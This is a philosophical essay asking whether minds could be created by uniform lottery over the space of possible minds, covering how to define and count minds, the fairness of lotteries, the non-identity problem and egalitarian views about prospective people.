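# Choosing which minds to create by uniform sampling from the space of possible minds

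## What is the space of possible minds, and what counts as one point in it?

The space of possible minds is the set of all the ways a mind could work. It includes the minds of humans, octopuses and crows, of any intelligent life on other planets, of creatures that could have evolved but never did, and of machines that nobody has built. The phrase dates from a 1984 paper, and writers on philosophy and artificial intelligence have since used it mainly to argue that human minds are a very small part of what is possible.

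Someone with the power to create minds of any design would have to decide which ones to create, and one proposal is to choose at random. A mind design is a specification of how a mind works, complete enough that someone could build or run the mind from it. The creator would fix a set of mind designs, give each an equal chance of being drawn, and instantiate the designs drawn, which means bringing minds of those designs into existence. Nobody seems to have defended this lottery at length in print, but it is a natural idea because it favours no design in the set. Whether it makes sense depends on questions that people have studied closely, such as what a probability is and when two programs are the same.

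### A set, a measure and a lottery

The proposal needs a set, a probability distribution and a way of sampling, and a throw of a die has all three. The set is the six faces. The distribution is a rule for how likely each face is, which is one sixth per face if the die is fair and something else if it is loaded. The throw is the sampling, and it yields one face. Each of the three can change while the others stay the same. For example, loading a die changes the distribution without adding a face, and a loaded die can still be thrown honestly.

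A fair die gives each of its six faces an equal chance. A dartboard has infinitely many points, and a dart that lands at random has zero chance of hitting any exact one, so a uniform distribution over the board has to be defined by regions instead. It gives regions of equal size equal probability, so it depends on how size is defined. A rule that assigns a size to each region of a space is called a measure, and on a dartboard the obvious measure is area.

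That dependence matters even for a dartboard with a radius of 20 centimetres. The disc within 10 centimetres of the centre has a quarter of the board's area, so a dart that is uniform by area lands there a quarter of the time. Now suppose a machine picks a distance from the centre, with all distances between 0 and 20 centimetres equally likely, and then picks a direction, with all directions equally likely. Its darts land in the inner disc half the time. This method is also uniform, but over distance rather than area.

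Uniform sampling needs a set of possible minds, a measure on that set, and a random draw. The draw is the easiest part, because a fair coin can supply as many random bits as needed. The measure is much harder, because there is no agreed way to say how large a region of minds is. But the set has to be defined before the measure. "An equal chance for every possible mind" has no definite meaning until it is clear what counts as one mind, just as "an equal chance for every face" would have none if it were unclear where one face of a die ended and the next began.

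### Maps of the space

The 1984 paper was "The structure of the space of possible minds" by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist. As Ball (2022) recounts in *The Book of Minds*, Sloman started from familiar differences between adults and infants, chimpanzees and mice, and identical computers running different programs. He concluded that many boundaries divide the space of possible systems, rather than a single one between things with minds and things without. In his words, "the space is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can and cannot do, and then explain which mechanisms give them those abilities.

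A discontinuity in this sense is a difference of kind. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) lists the dividing lines that Sloman used, including whether a system can model other minds, whether its programming is fixed, and whether it has motives about its own motives. Uniform sampling requires a way to compare the sizes of different parts of the space. A dartboard is a single piece, and its parts can be compared by area. If the space of minds is made of separate pieces, someone has to decide how much weight to give each one, and a survey of abilities does not supply those weights.

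In 2008, the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a more pictorial map, which Yampolskiy reproduces. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, a larger but still tiny circle contains all biological life, and the rest of the huge map is minds in general. The map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, which includes natural selection, a process that builds complex machinery without having a mind. Yudkowsky has used such maps to warn against sweeping claims about what all minds would do. The small size of the human circle does not show that a randomly chosen mind would almost certainly be nothing like a human, because the description gives no way to calculate the area of a region of minds.

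Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the set more precise by identifying minds with programs. He argues that if materialism is true, software can accurately simulate human and animal minds, and these simulations belong to the same class of objects as artificially intelligent programs. The space of minds is then the space of programs that would exhibit intelligence if suitably embodied. Since a string of binary digits can represent any program, each mind corresponds to a whole number. A materialist can still deny that a simulated mind is a mind, just as a simulated storm is not wet. Anyone who accepts the argument has a set definite enough for mathematics, which the lottery requires.

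Ivan Havel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, instead proposed an "intelligence space" with one axis for every conceivable ability. Some axes would have a numerical scale, others would record only weaker or stronger, and still others only present or absent. Each individual intelligence would be a single point. The non-numerical axes are a problem for uniform sampling because they don't define lengths. For example, an axis that records only weaker or stronger can't determine whether the step from a mouse to a dog is as long as the step from a dog to a human. Without lengths along its axes, the space has no volumes, so a uniform distribution over it is undefined.

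In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018), a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, asked which parts of the space contain consciousness and whether a high enough level of intelligence always brings it. He was inclined to think it doesn't. Aspects of consciousness that occur together in humans could occur separately in other beings, so a machine might be aware of its surroundings but have no emotions and no capacity to suffer. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) drew the space as a diagram with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. He put a brick in the bottom left-hand corner. He left the opposite bottom corner, for beings that are highly conscious and utterly unlike humans, empty and named it the "void of inscrutability". In the caption, he concedes that the diagram is philosophically problematic and its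 purpose "purely rhetorical", which is a good reason not to derive probabilities from it.

Biologists have long mapped the shapes of organisms in comparable spaces called morphospaces, and *Cognition spaces* (2026) applies the method to cognition in cells, brains, machines and mixed human–AI systems. Such maps typically show a few crowded regions and large voids. The paper attributes the voids to design principles, engineering difficulties, and evolutionary or physical constraints. A lottery over *possible* minds should include designs that evolution never happened to reach, but nobody could create a mind that the laws of physics rule out, however easy it is to describe. Whoever runs the lottery therefore has to say which kind of possibility they mean.

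### When two designs are the same mind

Suppose that neuroscientists have scanned a woman named Nora so thoroughly that a program can reproduce her mind. One team writes the program in the language C. Another team translates it, step for step, into the language Lisp. Then add three more files:

- a copy of the C program with a one-line comment that the computer ignores;
- an impossibly large table that lists, for every sequence of sights and sounds Nora could meet in a lifetime, what she would do next;
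- a C program for the mind of a man named Omar.

If these five files were all the designs there are, how many minds would be in the draw?

Under the strictest answer, two designs are the same mind only if their program files match symbol for symbol. All five files then count as different minds, including Nora in C, Nora in Lisp, and Nora in C with a comment. This is the natural choice for someone who wants a set that a computer can list, and it fits Yampolskiy's assignment of a number to each mind. His own examples draw distinctions nearly as fine. He counts two minds as different even if they differ only in whether their favourite number is N or N+1, or in whether they pause for one nanosecond or two after each step. But comparing program text ignores what the programs do. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls exact identity of source code overly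 strict for this reason, since adding spaces or comments yields programs that anybody would want to treat as the same.

Counting minds by behaviour gives a far coarser answer. A mind's behaviour here is the function from everything it could perceive to what it would then do. Two designs with the same function are the same mind, whatever goes on inside. The C and Lisp versions of Nora count as one mind, with or without the comment, and so does the table, because it gives Nora's response to every input. Two minds remain, Nora and Omar. A behaviourist would favour this criterion, and so would someone who cares about minds only for their effects on others. Yampolskiy represents minds as numbers, but he relies on this criterion when he asks how to verify that a copied mind is identical to the original. In his proposed test, the original questions the copy through a text-only channel about passwords,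 preferences and recent dreams, or a third party checks whether the two always give the same answer.

Such a test samples only some behaviour, but the criterion covers all of it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), on the legal identity of AI agents, points out that two running copies of a system might behave similarly while pursuing different goals. If those goals would lead the copies to act differently in a situation that has not come up, their full behaviour already differs, though no one has observed the difference. Analysing the code cannot always reveal whether two systems differ, because no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function.

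People usually object to behaviour as a criterion because it ignores how a result comes about. Doubrovinski's example is the standard computing problem of finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. An efficient method and a brute-force search through every possible network return identical answers, yet nobody would call them the same method. Someone who thinks that a mind consists in its thinking will likewise distinguish Nora from the table, because Nora remembers, weighs things up and decides, while the table only retrieves an entry.

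A third candidate is internal computational organisation. Two designs are the same mind if they go through the same steps, even when the steps are written in different languages. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would want this criterion, since they hold that a mental state is defined by its role among other states. It sorts the five files into three minds: Nora (in C, in C with a comment, and in Lisp), the table, and Omar. It also seems to be what people mean when they say that the same mind could move from a brain to a computer.

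The phrase "the same steps" is hard to make precise. Computer scientists have a parallel problem with algorithms, which they think of as more abstract than the programs that implement them. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) reject the hope of defining an algorithm as a class of equivalent programs, arguing that no precise equivalence relation captures the idea. One of their cases is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Given 21 and 6, a version that uses division takes the remainder of 21 divided by 6, which is 3, and then finds that 3 divides 6 exactly. A version that uses subtraction reduces 21 to 15, 9 and then 3, reduces 6 to 3, and stops because the two numbers are now equal. Both give 3, but whether they are the same method is open to debate. On a very simple computer that represents numbers as rows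 of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference disappears. Whether two methods take the same steps therefore depends on how much detail one uses to describe the steps.

Blass and colleagues add that the answer can depend on what one wants the algorithm for, and that a series of tiny changes can turn one algorithm into a plainly different one with no obvious place to draw a line. Yanofsky, whose *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* tried to build the equivalence relation for a limited class of programs, concedes much of this. Any such relation must lie between counting every program as its own algorithm and counting all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. He calls the choice of where to stop in between "really a subjective decision". The question is hardly settled for Nora when it is still open for a method that fits on four lines.

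Doubrovinski's response is to stop asking for a yes or no and to measure a distance. A metric is a rule that assigns a distance to each pair of points, and his applies to programs *i* and *j* that compute the same function. Consider procedures that rewrite programs and that never change what any program computes, whichever program one feeds them. A chain of such procedures may lead from *i* to *j*. Score the chain by its most complicated link, where the complexity K of a procedure is the length of the shortest program for it. The distance is the lowest score that any chain achieves:

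d(i, j) = min over chains s₁, …, sₙ from i to j of max { K(s₁), …, K(sₙ) }

By this standard, Nora in C and Nora in Lisp are close, because a general translator between the languages would turn one into the other, so the distance between them cannot be much more than the translator's length. But there is no limit to how far apart two programs with the same function can be. If there were, a finite set of rewriting procedures could generate every program with that function from a single starting program. A computer could then list them all, which computability theory shows is impossible.

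The result is less helpful for minds than it first appears. The metric compares only designs with the same behaviour, so it leaves the distance between Nora and Omar undefined. It may also miss the contrast between Nora and her table, which motivated the appeal to organisation. Suppose Nora's program explicitly limits how long it runs and how much input it accepts. A short, general procedure could run any such program on every permitted input and write down the answers. Because that procedure is short and preserves function, the metric would place Nora and her table close together. Knowing how far apart designs are also doesn't by itself determine how much probability a region of them should get.

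Under the remaining criterion, two designs are the same mind if they have the same experience type, meaning that everything would feel the same from the inside. Someone who thinks that creating a mind matters because of what the mind will undergo has reason to prefer this criterion to the others. *Categorical AI phenomenology* (2026) sketches a mathematics for it, intended to cover humans, animals, AI systems and aliens. Experiences are points in a state space, whose structure lies in how actual experiences relate to possible ones. Descriptions of experience are mostly statements about possible paths through that space. On this picture, Nora is a path or a whole region of paths. A lottery over points would draw only a single moment of experience, so drawing a life would require a lottery over paths.

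Counting minds by experience type ignores any difference that isn't felt and excludes minds without experience. How it sorts the five files depends on a theory of consciousness. If organisation determines experience, the three Noras have the same experience type. If only living tissue can feel, none of the files has one. People assume there must be a fact about whether it is like anything to be a given thing, but Shanahan, following Wittgenstein, doubts that there always is. Without such a fact, the lottery has no definite point to draw.

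| Criterion | Two designs are the same mind when | Minds among the five files | Omar's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program text | the files match symbol for symbol | 5 | 1/5 |
| Behaviour | they would respond alike to everything they could perceive | 2 | 1/2 |
| Internal organisation | they go through the same steps, at some chosen level of detail | 3 | 1/3 |
| Experience type | they would feel the same from the inside | 2, if organisation fixes experience and the table feels nothing | 1/2 |

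Omar's chance varies between one in five and one in two depending on the criterion, even though the files stay the same. Program text has the least to do with minds of any criterion, but it is the only one under which a computer could always check whether two draws are the same mind.

A definition of a point must also specify how much of a mind's history is part of its design. Yampolskiy notes that identical twins have distinct minds despite sharing a blueprint, and infers that copies of a mind diverge as soon as they start to learn different things. If memories are part of the design, Nora on Monday and Nora on Tuesday are two points. Otherwise, one point covers every life that could develop from the same starting design.

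Designs also differ from the individuals that result from them. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of an AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, which might count as one agent or seventeen. Philosophers also disagree about how to count individuals in language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that David Chalmers considers identifying the individual with the model (the abstract function that its trained parameters define), with a running instance of it, or with a "thread", a succession of instances that take over one conversation from each other. He rejects the model, partly because it does not change during a conversation as an instance does. Jonathan Birch rejects all three candidates. The lottery draws designs, and the model is the candidate closest to a design. If Chalmers is right about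 threads, a single draw could give rise to millions of individuals, so giving every design an equal chance would not give every individual an equal chance.

### Where the space ends

Even if we agreed on when two minds are the same, we would still have to decide what counts as a mind. Yampolskiy provisionally defines a mind as an instantiated intelligence with knowledge about its environment, and he sets aside rocks, which some philosophers credit with mind-like properties. But he also considers the idea that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer able to run any program, is a kind of mind. If so, one of the simplest minds consists of 22 instructions. Many readers will feel that this is too few for a mind, but they won't be able to say how many would be enough.

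Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argues that ordinary concepts of mind are cluster concepts, meaning that they draw on a bundle of features from which no fixed selection is necessary and sufficient. If a system has some of the features and lacks others, there may be no answer to whether it has a mind. That is tolerable in conversation, and Sloman thought it more fruitful anyway to compare systems in detail than to sort them into minds and non-minds. But uniform sampling requires a definite set to sample from, so someone has to decide for every system, including thermostats and bacteria, whether it counts as a mind.

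Even a sharp definition might be impossible to apply. Yampolskiy describes listing all minds by checking each whole number in turn and keeping those that encode a mind. The obstacle is Rice's theorem (1953), which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the check. This makes the check feasible but excludes any program that would first show intelligence after the limit, so the limit becomes part of the definition of a mind. The theorem concerns the functions that programs compute, so it applies most directly if being a mind is a matter of behaviour. It does not apply directly if being a mind depends on organisation or experience, but people who hold that view have no agreed test to apply.

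Yampolskiy grants that a string of symbols on a disk is not a mind, so he requires a mind to be embodied. A universal computer running the program meets this requirement, as does a simulated body in a simulated world. Shanahan requires more. He calls today's chatbots disembodied because they do not interact in continuous time with a lasting world through a body located in it. A chatbot's computation can pause for a year between two words without affecting its output, whereas a child who paused while catching a ball would drop it. Shanahan considers this fuller kind of embodiment the foundation of biological minds, and on that view a program alone is at most part of a mind's design.

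The two positions give the same program different numbers of entries in the lottery. If the program is the whole design, Nora counts once, whether her program controls a pair of arms or a text terminal. If the body is part of the design, those are two entries, and a program that could run ten thousand kinds of body gets ten thousand entries. Yampolskiy does not quite settle on either position. He treats embodiment as a background condition when he defines the space, but he counts the same design with additional sensors as another mind when he argues that the space is infinite.

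### Choosing minds, predicting them, and being one of them

Forecasting also uses probabilities over minds. To predict which minds people or evolution will produce, a forecaster needs a distribution that matches the world, with most of its weight on designs that are easy to produce, useful or close to something that already exists. Crowded regions and voids of the kind that *Cognition spaces* describes are evidence for such a forecast. A forecaster who spread probability evenly over all designs would make bad predictions. In the lottery, the draw itself determines which minds come to exist, so the chosen distribution cannot be false in the way a forecast can, though it may be unfair or have terrible results.

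Philosophers also discuss a form of reasoning in which a person who doesn't know her place in the world treats herself as a random sample from all the observers there are, and draws conclusions about how many there are or what most of them are like. Nobody actually draws a sample; she assumes randomness to handle her own ignorance. She infers facts about a population from one mind, whereas the lottery creates a population by sampling from a distribution. She also counts observers rather than designs, so a design with a billion living copies counts a billion times in her reasoning but only once in a lottery over designs.

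## Why choose minds by lottery, and would the lottery be fair?

The simplest argument for a lottery is that people who choose minds will probably favour minds like their own. A human creator might pick curious, sociable, talkative designs and regard this as good judgement. With a random draw, her preferences don't affect which designs in the set come to exist.

A lottery also requires only a list of designs, so no one has to rank lives. Picking the best minds would mean comparing, say, a mind absorbed alone in its surroundings, as an octopus is, with a mind that spends a century proving theorems, and few people would trust anyone's verdict. Some comparisons are easy, though. A uniform lottery gives a mind that would live in constant agony the same chance as one that would enjoy its life, and uncertainty about values isn't enough to justify treating those two alike.

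Finally, a lottery with many draws hedges against error about what is valuable. Suppose the creator believes that only pleasure matters, and she makes a billion copies of the mind most capable of it. If understanding or friendship is what matters, she has produced almost nothing of value. A billion random draws would reduce this risk by producing many kinds of mind. But she could also hedge deliberately, by listing ten theories of value and giving each an equal share of the minds. If good designs are rare, this would produce many more of them than random draws would. The risk of error is therefore a reason to create several kinds of mind, but it doesn't show that every design should have an equal chance.

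The usual alternative to both lotteries and careful ranking is demand, where companies build what people will pay for. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a January forecast for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates that this could produce hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, although the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain observable traits, such as consistent goals and a stable personality, and leaves open whether it is conscious.

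In the median case, the most numerous are virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. In the average across all scenarios, which gives more weight to unlikely futures with enormous populations, the largest contributors are participants in simulations and replacements for white-collar workers. Shiller also thinks companies might design personalities to suit public taste, making them blander if people dislike person-like AI, or using charismatic characters to win brand loyalty if people like it.

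Minds selected by demand would each exist because they were useful or pleasing to somebody else. A lottery would remove that condition, which is part of its appeal. But selection by demand is unfair to unwanted designs only if those designs have a claim to something, and whether they do depends on what makes a lottery fair.

### What a lottery gives the people in it

Philosophers have mostly studied lotteries in cases of rescue. Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, imagines three castaways on one island and two on another. A monster is about to kill them all, and a boat can reach only one island in time. John Taurek argued in 1977 that a rescuer has a separate obligation to each person, and that these obligations do not add up to a stronger obligation to save the larger group. On this view, each castaway should get the greatest chance of rescue that everyone else can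 have too. Flipping a coin between the islands gives everyone a chance of one half. Sailing straight to the larger island saves three people for certain but leaves the other two with no chance. Drawing one castaway's name at random and sailing to that person's island gives each person on the larger island a three-fifths chance and each person on the smaller island a two-fifths chance. Taurek said he would flip the coin, though Walden notes that he never explicitly called this the only right course.

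Frances Kamm objected that the coin flip would be the same however many people were on either island. Walden takes her to mean that it shows equal respect to islands rather than to people. A creation lottery has the same problem, since Omar's chance depends on whether the creator draws from the five files or from the two behaviours. Drawing a file is like drawing a castaway's name, while drawing a behaviour is like flipping a coin between islands. Each method gives equal chances to the things it draws from, so we can't tell which is fair without knowing whether files, behaviours or something else can have claims.

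John Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, where a person has a claim to a good if it is owed to her. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, nobody can satisfy both, so some unfairness is inevitable. A lottery reduces it by giving each patient an equal chance of the kidney, which Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". He also thinks that other considerations can outweigh fairness. He agrees with Taurek about what is fair to the castaways, but holds that the good of saving more people often matters more. So even if mind designs had claims, a large enough difference in how good their lives would be could justify abandoning the lottery.

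In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning asks whether a lottery is morally required even in the case most favourable to one, where a rescuer can save only one of two people and nothing relevant distinguishes them. He examines three accounts of why it might be and rejects them all.

Broome's is one of them. To show what is wrong with it, Henning imagines several hungry people and one can of food. Someone could give everybody a can opener and then allocate the can. Under that procedure, everyone has reason to want an opener. But nobody has reason to prefer that procedure to one that gives the can and a single opener to the same person, and it would be a mean joke to tell the losers that at least they got an opener. Henning thinks chances are similar. They matter when we calculate what a person can expect, but they are not a further benefit. Suppose a rescuer will either flip a fair coin or save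 the person whose name she has already written down, and you think the name is equally likely to be yours or the other person's. If all you care about is being rescued, you have no reason to pay for the coin flip.

Another argument for lotteries is that they keep bad reasons, such as racism or sexism, out of a decision. Henning accepts that this matters but argues that other methods also exclude such reasons. The rescuer could save whoever blinks next, or whoever has the next birthday, without treating anyone as worth less, even though people's chances would be unequal. By the same reasoning, a creator could avoid favouritism by picking designs with any arbitrary rule, so impartiality alone does not require a uniform distribution.

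Henning also points out that bias can enter before a lottery is held. A sexist rescuer will probably not see the woman's claim as equal to the man's, so he won't think the case calls for a lottery. This is a serious problem for a lottery that is supposed to prevent favouritism towards human-like minds, because the creator can adopt a definition of "mind" that excludes the strangest designs and then draw fairly from the rest.

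On the remaining account, a fair lottery is required because it is the only option that everyone involved has sufficient reason to accept. That is even harder to believe about a lottery for creation than about one for rescue. A castaway has every reason to enter a lottery for rescue, but if we ask what each possible mind would accept, those facing lives of unrelieved suffering would have reason to refuse to enter.

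Henning does not think lotteries are wrong, and he grants that they can be a practical way to make hard decisions. If he is right, a creator may draw lots but would not wrong anyone by simply picking a mind.

### Losers who never exist

The castaways exist when the coin lands, but the losers of a creation lottery are merely possible minds, which someone could have created but never did. It is hard to see how losing could wrong a mind that never exists.

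A choice that determines who exists can seem wrong even though it is worse for nobody. Derek Parfit made this difficulty, called the non-identity problem, famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his cases, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child now instead of waiting. Her child gets a bad start in life, though the life is still worth living. If she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child, so waiting would not have been better for the child she had. Yet most people think she had a strong reason to wait.

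Suppose a creation lottery produces Omar, who has a limited but worthwhile life. He cannot complain that the lottery made him worse off, because a different draw would have produced someone else. The minds that were not drawn never existed, so they cannot complain either. But all of this would be equally true if the creator had rigged the draw in Omar's favour or picked him out of personal preference. If an act can be wrong only when it wrongs somebody, a rigged lottery seems no worse than a fair one.

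Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, describes a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists to complain, and Pummer says there can be no "ghostly" complaints against failing to create happy people. He adds that this does not mean ignoring the welfare of merely possible people. Another button would create Miserable Zeke, and pressing it would bring into existence someone who can object to its being pressed. In a creation lottery, then, the minds with the clearest complaints would be those that were created and had bad lives.

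Parfit responded by giving up the assumption that a bad choice must be bad for someone. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have a lower quality of life than those who would have lived instead. This explains why the girl should wait, and it gives a reason to criticise a creator who makes minds with poor lives when she could have made flourishing ones. But it does not support the lottery, because the creator would best satisfy Parfit's principle by choosing the designs with the best lives, which requires the ranking that the lottery was supposed to make unnecessary.

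Moral actualism is one version of the view that merely possible people count for nothing. It holds that only an act's effects on actual people determine whether the act is right or wrong. In *Voices from another world*, Caspar Hare (2007) objects that, on this view, whether an act is wrong can depend on whether anyone performs it. Suppose pressing a button would create Zeke, who would be miserable. If nobody presses it, Zeke is not an actual person, so his misery doesn't count and pressing is permissible. If somebody does press it, Zeke is actual and pressing was wrong. This permission is useless to a creator who must decide in advance which designs to include, because it disappears once the creator acts on it.

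The actualist's best reply is to judge each option by the interests of the people who would exist if someone took it. Zeke's misery then counts against pressing his button even before anyone has pressed it, but Eve's happiness doesn't count against leaving her button alone, because she would then never exist. One problem with this reply is that a creator who had to press one of two buttons, each of which would create a different miserable person, would act wrongly whatever she did. Still, the reply lets a possible mind's interest in not having a terrible life restrict what we do without giving that mind any claim to be selected, and a defender of the lottery needs the two to go together.

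According to the forum post *Mistakes with nonexistent people*, people who will not exist whatever we choose do not matter to our choices, but people who would exist under some of those choices do. In a uniform lottery, every design in the set could be drawn, so the creator cannot dismiss any of them on this ground.

In his later book *The Limits of Kindness*, Hare argues that our concern for one person should extend to choices between different people. A review of the book describes his argument using a long chain of possible worlds. The first world contains a particular baby, and in each later world the baby is slightly different and slightly better off. Since every change is small, it seems to be the same child from one world to the next, and anyone who cares about that child should prefer the later world. If preferences are transitive, we should then prefer the last world to the first,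 even though a completely different child lives in it. The reviewer doubts that premises this weak can support such a strong conclusion.

With mind designs, the chain could be literal, because a programmer could turn Nora's file into Omar's one bit at a time. Most of the files along the way might not run, so she would have to find a sequence of working minds, each with a better life than the last. If she could, Hare's argument would support choosing the better-off design at the end. On his argument, as on Parfit's principle, merely possible minds have some moral weight, and that weight favours selection over chance.

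### Equal prospects or equal chances

An egalitarian view that covers people who may never exist might seem the most favorable to the lottery. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve develops such a view in *Equality for Prospective People* (2021). He begins with a pregnancy in which the mother will develop one of two medical conditions, each with probability one half. Untreated, either would leave her child with a merely tolerable life, at a well-being level of 30. We can develop either treatment A, which raises the child to 90 under the first condition and does nothing under the second, or treatment B, which raises the child to just under 60 under both.

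If the child will be Chad whichever condition she develops, Voorhoeve recommends A, because it gives Chad an expected well-being of 60, slightly more than B does. Now suppose Dylan would be born if she developed the first condition and Ed if she developed the second. Treatment A would give Dylan an excellent life and do nothing for Ed. Voorhoeve now recommends B, even though it gives a slightly lower average. Ed could fairly object that A reserved all the benefits for Dylan, when we could have divided nearly the same amount equally between them. Voorhoeve thinks equal concern applies to both, even though only one of them will exist.

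Voorhoeve is interested in how well a person's life can be expected to go *if that person comes to exist*. He denies that possible people also have a claim to equal chances of existing. Such a claim would imply a vast and previously unnoticed inequality between everyone who ever has a good life and all the merely possible people who never get one. It would also give us a reason to make two possible people roughly equally likely to exist, in effect by holding a lottery between them, even when one would have a better life. He finds both implications unappealing.

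Voorhoeve tests his position with Fred, who has a one-third chance of existing, and George, who has a two-thirds chance. We could give whichever child comes to exist a life worth 60. Or we could compensate Fred for his poor odds by making his life worth 90 and George's 45. If non-existence counts as zero, each would then have an expected value of 30. Voorhoeve thinks it would be unconscionable to take benefits from George because Fred was less likely to exist.

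A defender of the creation lottery could accept the implications that Voorhoeve finds unappealing. She could add that he finds attractive the view that a good life is better for a person than never existing, which makes it less obvious why nobody has a claim to a chance at such a life. Her reply is consistent, but the example of Fred and George shows that if chances of existence matter in their own right, we would have some reason to leave one child worse off because that child was more likely to exist.

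Jake Nebel has raised another objection to Voorhoeve's kind of egalitarianism. Suppose one option would produce either Hal, with well-being slightly over 90, or Ian, with well-being slightly over 30, depending on which condition the mother develops. The other option would produce Ian in both cases, at exactly 90 or exactly 30. The option with Hal leads to higher well-being whatever happens, yet Voorhoeve would reject it if the gain is small enough, because it gives Ian much worse prospects than Hal. Nebel thinks an option that does better in every case must be better. Voorhoeve answers that an outcome's value also depends on how fair people's prospects were, just as it can be better to have allocated a kidney by lottery even if the delay left both patients in more pain.

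Applied to minds, Voorhoeve's view counts against a uniform draw. Some designs would have excellent prospects if created and others poor ones, and he wants to reduce this inequality. A creator who agreed with him could limit the draw to designs with similar prospects, or prepare a world in which any mind drawn would do about equally well. His theory assumes that the number of people is fixed and that all their lives are worth living, so she would already have excluded designs for minds whose lives would not be worth living.

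### What such a small chance is worth

Suppose that each design is a file of a trillion bits and that every such file counts as a mind. There are then 2 to the power of a trillion designs, or about 10 to the power of 301,029,995,664. Let the creator instantiate 10⁵⁰ minds, roughly one for every atom in the Earth. A given design's chance of being among them is about

10⁵⁰ ÷ 10^301,029,995,664 = 10^−301,029,995,614.

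Creating all those minds changes only the last two digits of the exponent. If the chance were printed as a decimal at 3,000 digits a page, it would begin with about a hundred million pages of zeros.

If a chance of a good life is worth a proportional share of that life, each design receives almost nothing from the lottery. Suppose the creator rigs the draw by excluding half of the designs and doubling the chances of the other half. Each excluded design loses only the minute fraction of a life that its chance was worth. Together the excluded designs lose half of the 10⁵⁰ lives, but the favoured designs gain exactly as much, so anyone who adds up gains and losses should be indifferent to the rigging. Anyone who follows Taurek and considers claims one at a time finds no complaint large enough to outweigh a moment's inconvenience to someone who exists.

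Equality might still matter however little there is to divide. Even a small difference between two claimants is unequal treatment, and people do sometimes object to unequal treatment over trivial sums. But on Broome's account, fairness competes with other goods. If a creator could replace 10⁵⁰ random minds with 10⁵⁰ flourishing ones, it is difficult to see how such a small unfairness to each design could outweigh the benefit.

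An equal chance also does little for anyone after the draw. In a passage that Henning quotes, Caspar Hare observes that a person who dies is not significantly better off for having had a high chance of living. A rescuer who flips a coin can at least tell the losing castaway that he nearly won, since the coin could easily have landed the other way. A creator can't offer the minds that lose even this consolation, because they never exist, and it would be false anyway because each had only a tiny chance of being chosen.

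### Embryos and the natural lottery

Prospective parents who use in vitro fertilisation already face a small version of the creator's choice. In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Julian Savulescu imagined a couple with two embryos, one of which has a genetic predisposition to asthma. He argued for a principle he called procreative beneficence, that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life they can expect to go best given the available information. The principle depends on how the two possible lives compare, not on harm to the child with asthma, who would otherwise never have existed. Flipping a coin would give each embryo an equal chance, but on Savulescu's view the parents would be ignoring a good reason to choose the embryo without the predisposition.

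Others have defended leaving children's traits to chance. In *The Future of Human Nature*, Jürgen Habermas worried that a person whose traits somebody else had designed might be unable to see herself as the author of her own life. He also thought she would be in an unequal relationship with her designer that she could never reverse. Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection*, criticised the desire to master the mystery of birth, and argued that parents should appreciate children as gifts and remain open to what they did not choose. Both were more troubled by enhancement than by disease prevention. They were concerned with the relationship between parents and the children they actually have, and neither claimed that every possible child is owed an equal chance of existing.

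A random draw would answer part of Habermas's worry, because nobody would have decided on Omar's temperament. But somebody would have chosen the set of designs and the odds, knowing she could have chosen differently, and a miserable mind could reasonably resent that decision. Human reproduction also draws from a very narrow range. Each embryo combines genes from two people who survived to adulthood, and parents who leave things to chance can expect a recognisably human child they know how to care for. Openness to whatever arrives is much easier to recommend under those conditions than when the draw includes every possible mind.

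Savulescu's principle also becomes harder to apply as the options become less alike. Most people can compare two lives that are similar except that one includes asthma, but they can't compare the octopus-like mind with the mathematician. A lottery is most plausible between options like these, once the creator has removed the clearly worse designs and has no further reason to prefer one of the rest. Such a lottery would exclude most of the space of possible minds.

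### Egan's restricted lottery

The novelist Greg Egan (1997) imagined a detailed version of a restricted lottery in *Orphanogenesis*, an excerpt from his novel *Diaspora*. In a society of software minds, a program called the conceptory creates children. It usually follows the parents' wishes, but occasionally creates an orphan with no parents. Every mind grows from a "seed" of a billion fields, each holding one of 64 possible instruction codes.

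To make an orphan, the conceptory treats the fields differently according to what past experience has revealed about them:

- It leaves the infrastructure fields alone, because only one code is known to work in each and together they build the basic architecture of a mind.
- In trait fields, where several codes are known to be safe, it picks one of the safe codes at random.
- Of the fields in which nobody has tried any alternative, it selects a thousand and gives each a random code. The others keep the code that has worked before.

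The thousand untested fields make up only a millionth of the total, but they alone allow 64¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶. A uniform draw over all seeds would randomise every field, including those where any change is expected to prevent a mind from developing.

The conceptory also monitors each orphan as it grows and stops the process at the first sign of dysfunction. This is a form of rejection sampling, which means drawing at random and discarding every draw that fails a test. The test has to come before the developing mind becomes aware of itself, because from then on it is a citizen, and nobody can alter it without its consent. A citizen who went mad could remain in confusion and pain for a very long time, too damaged to authorise help or to choose to die.

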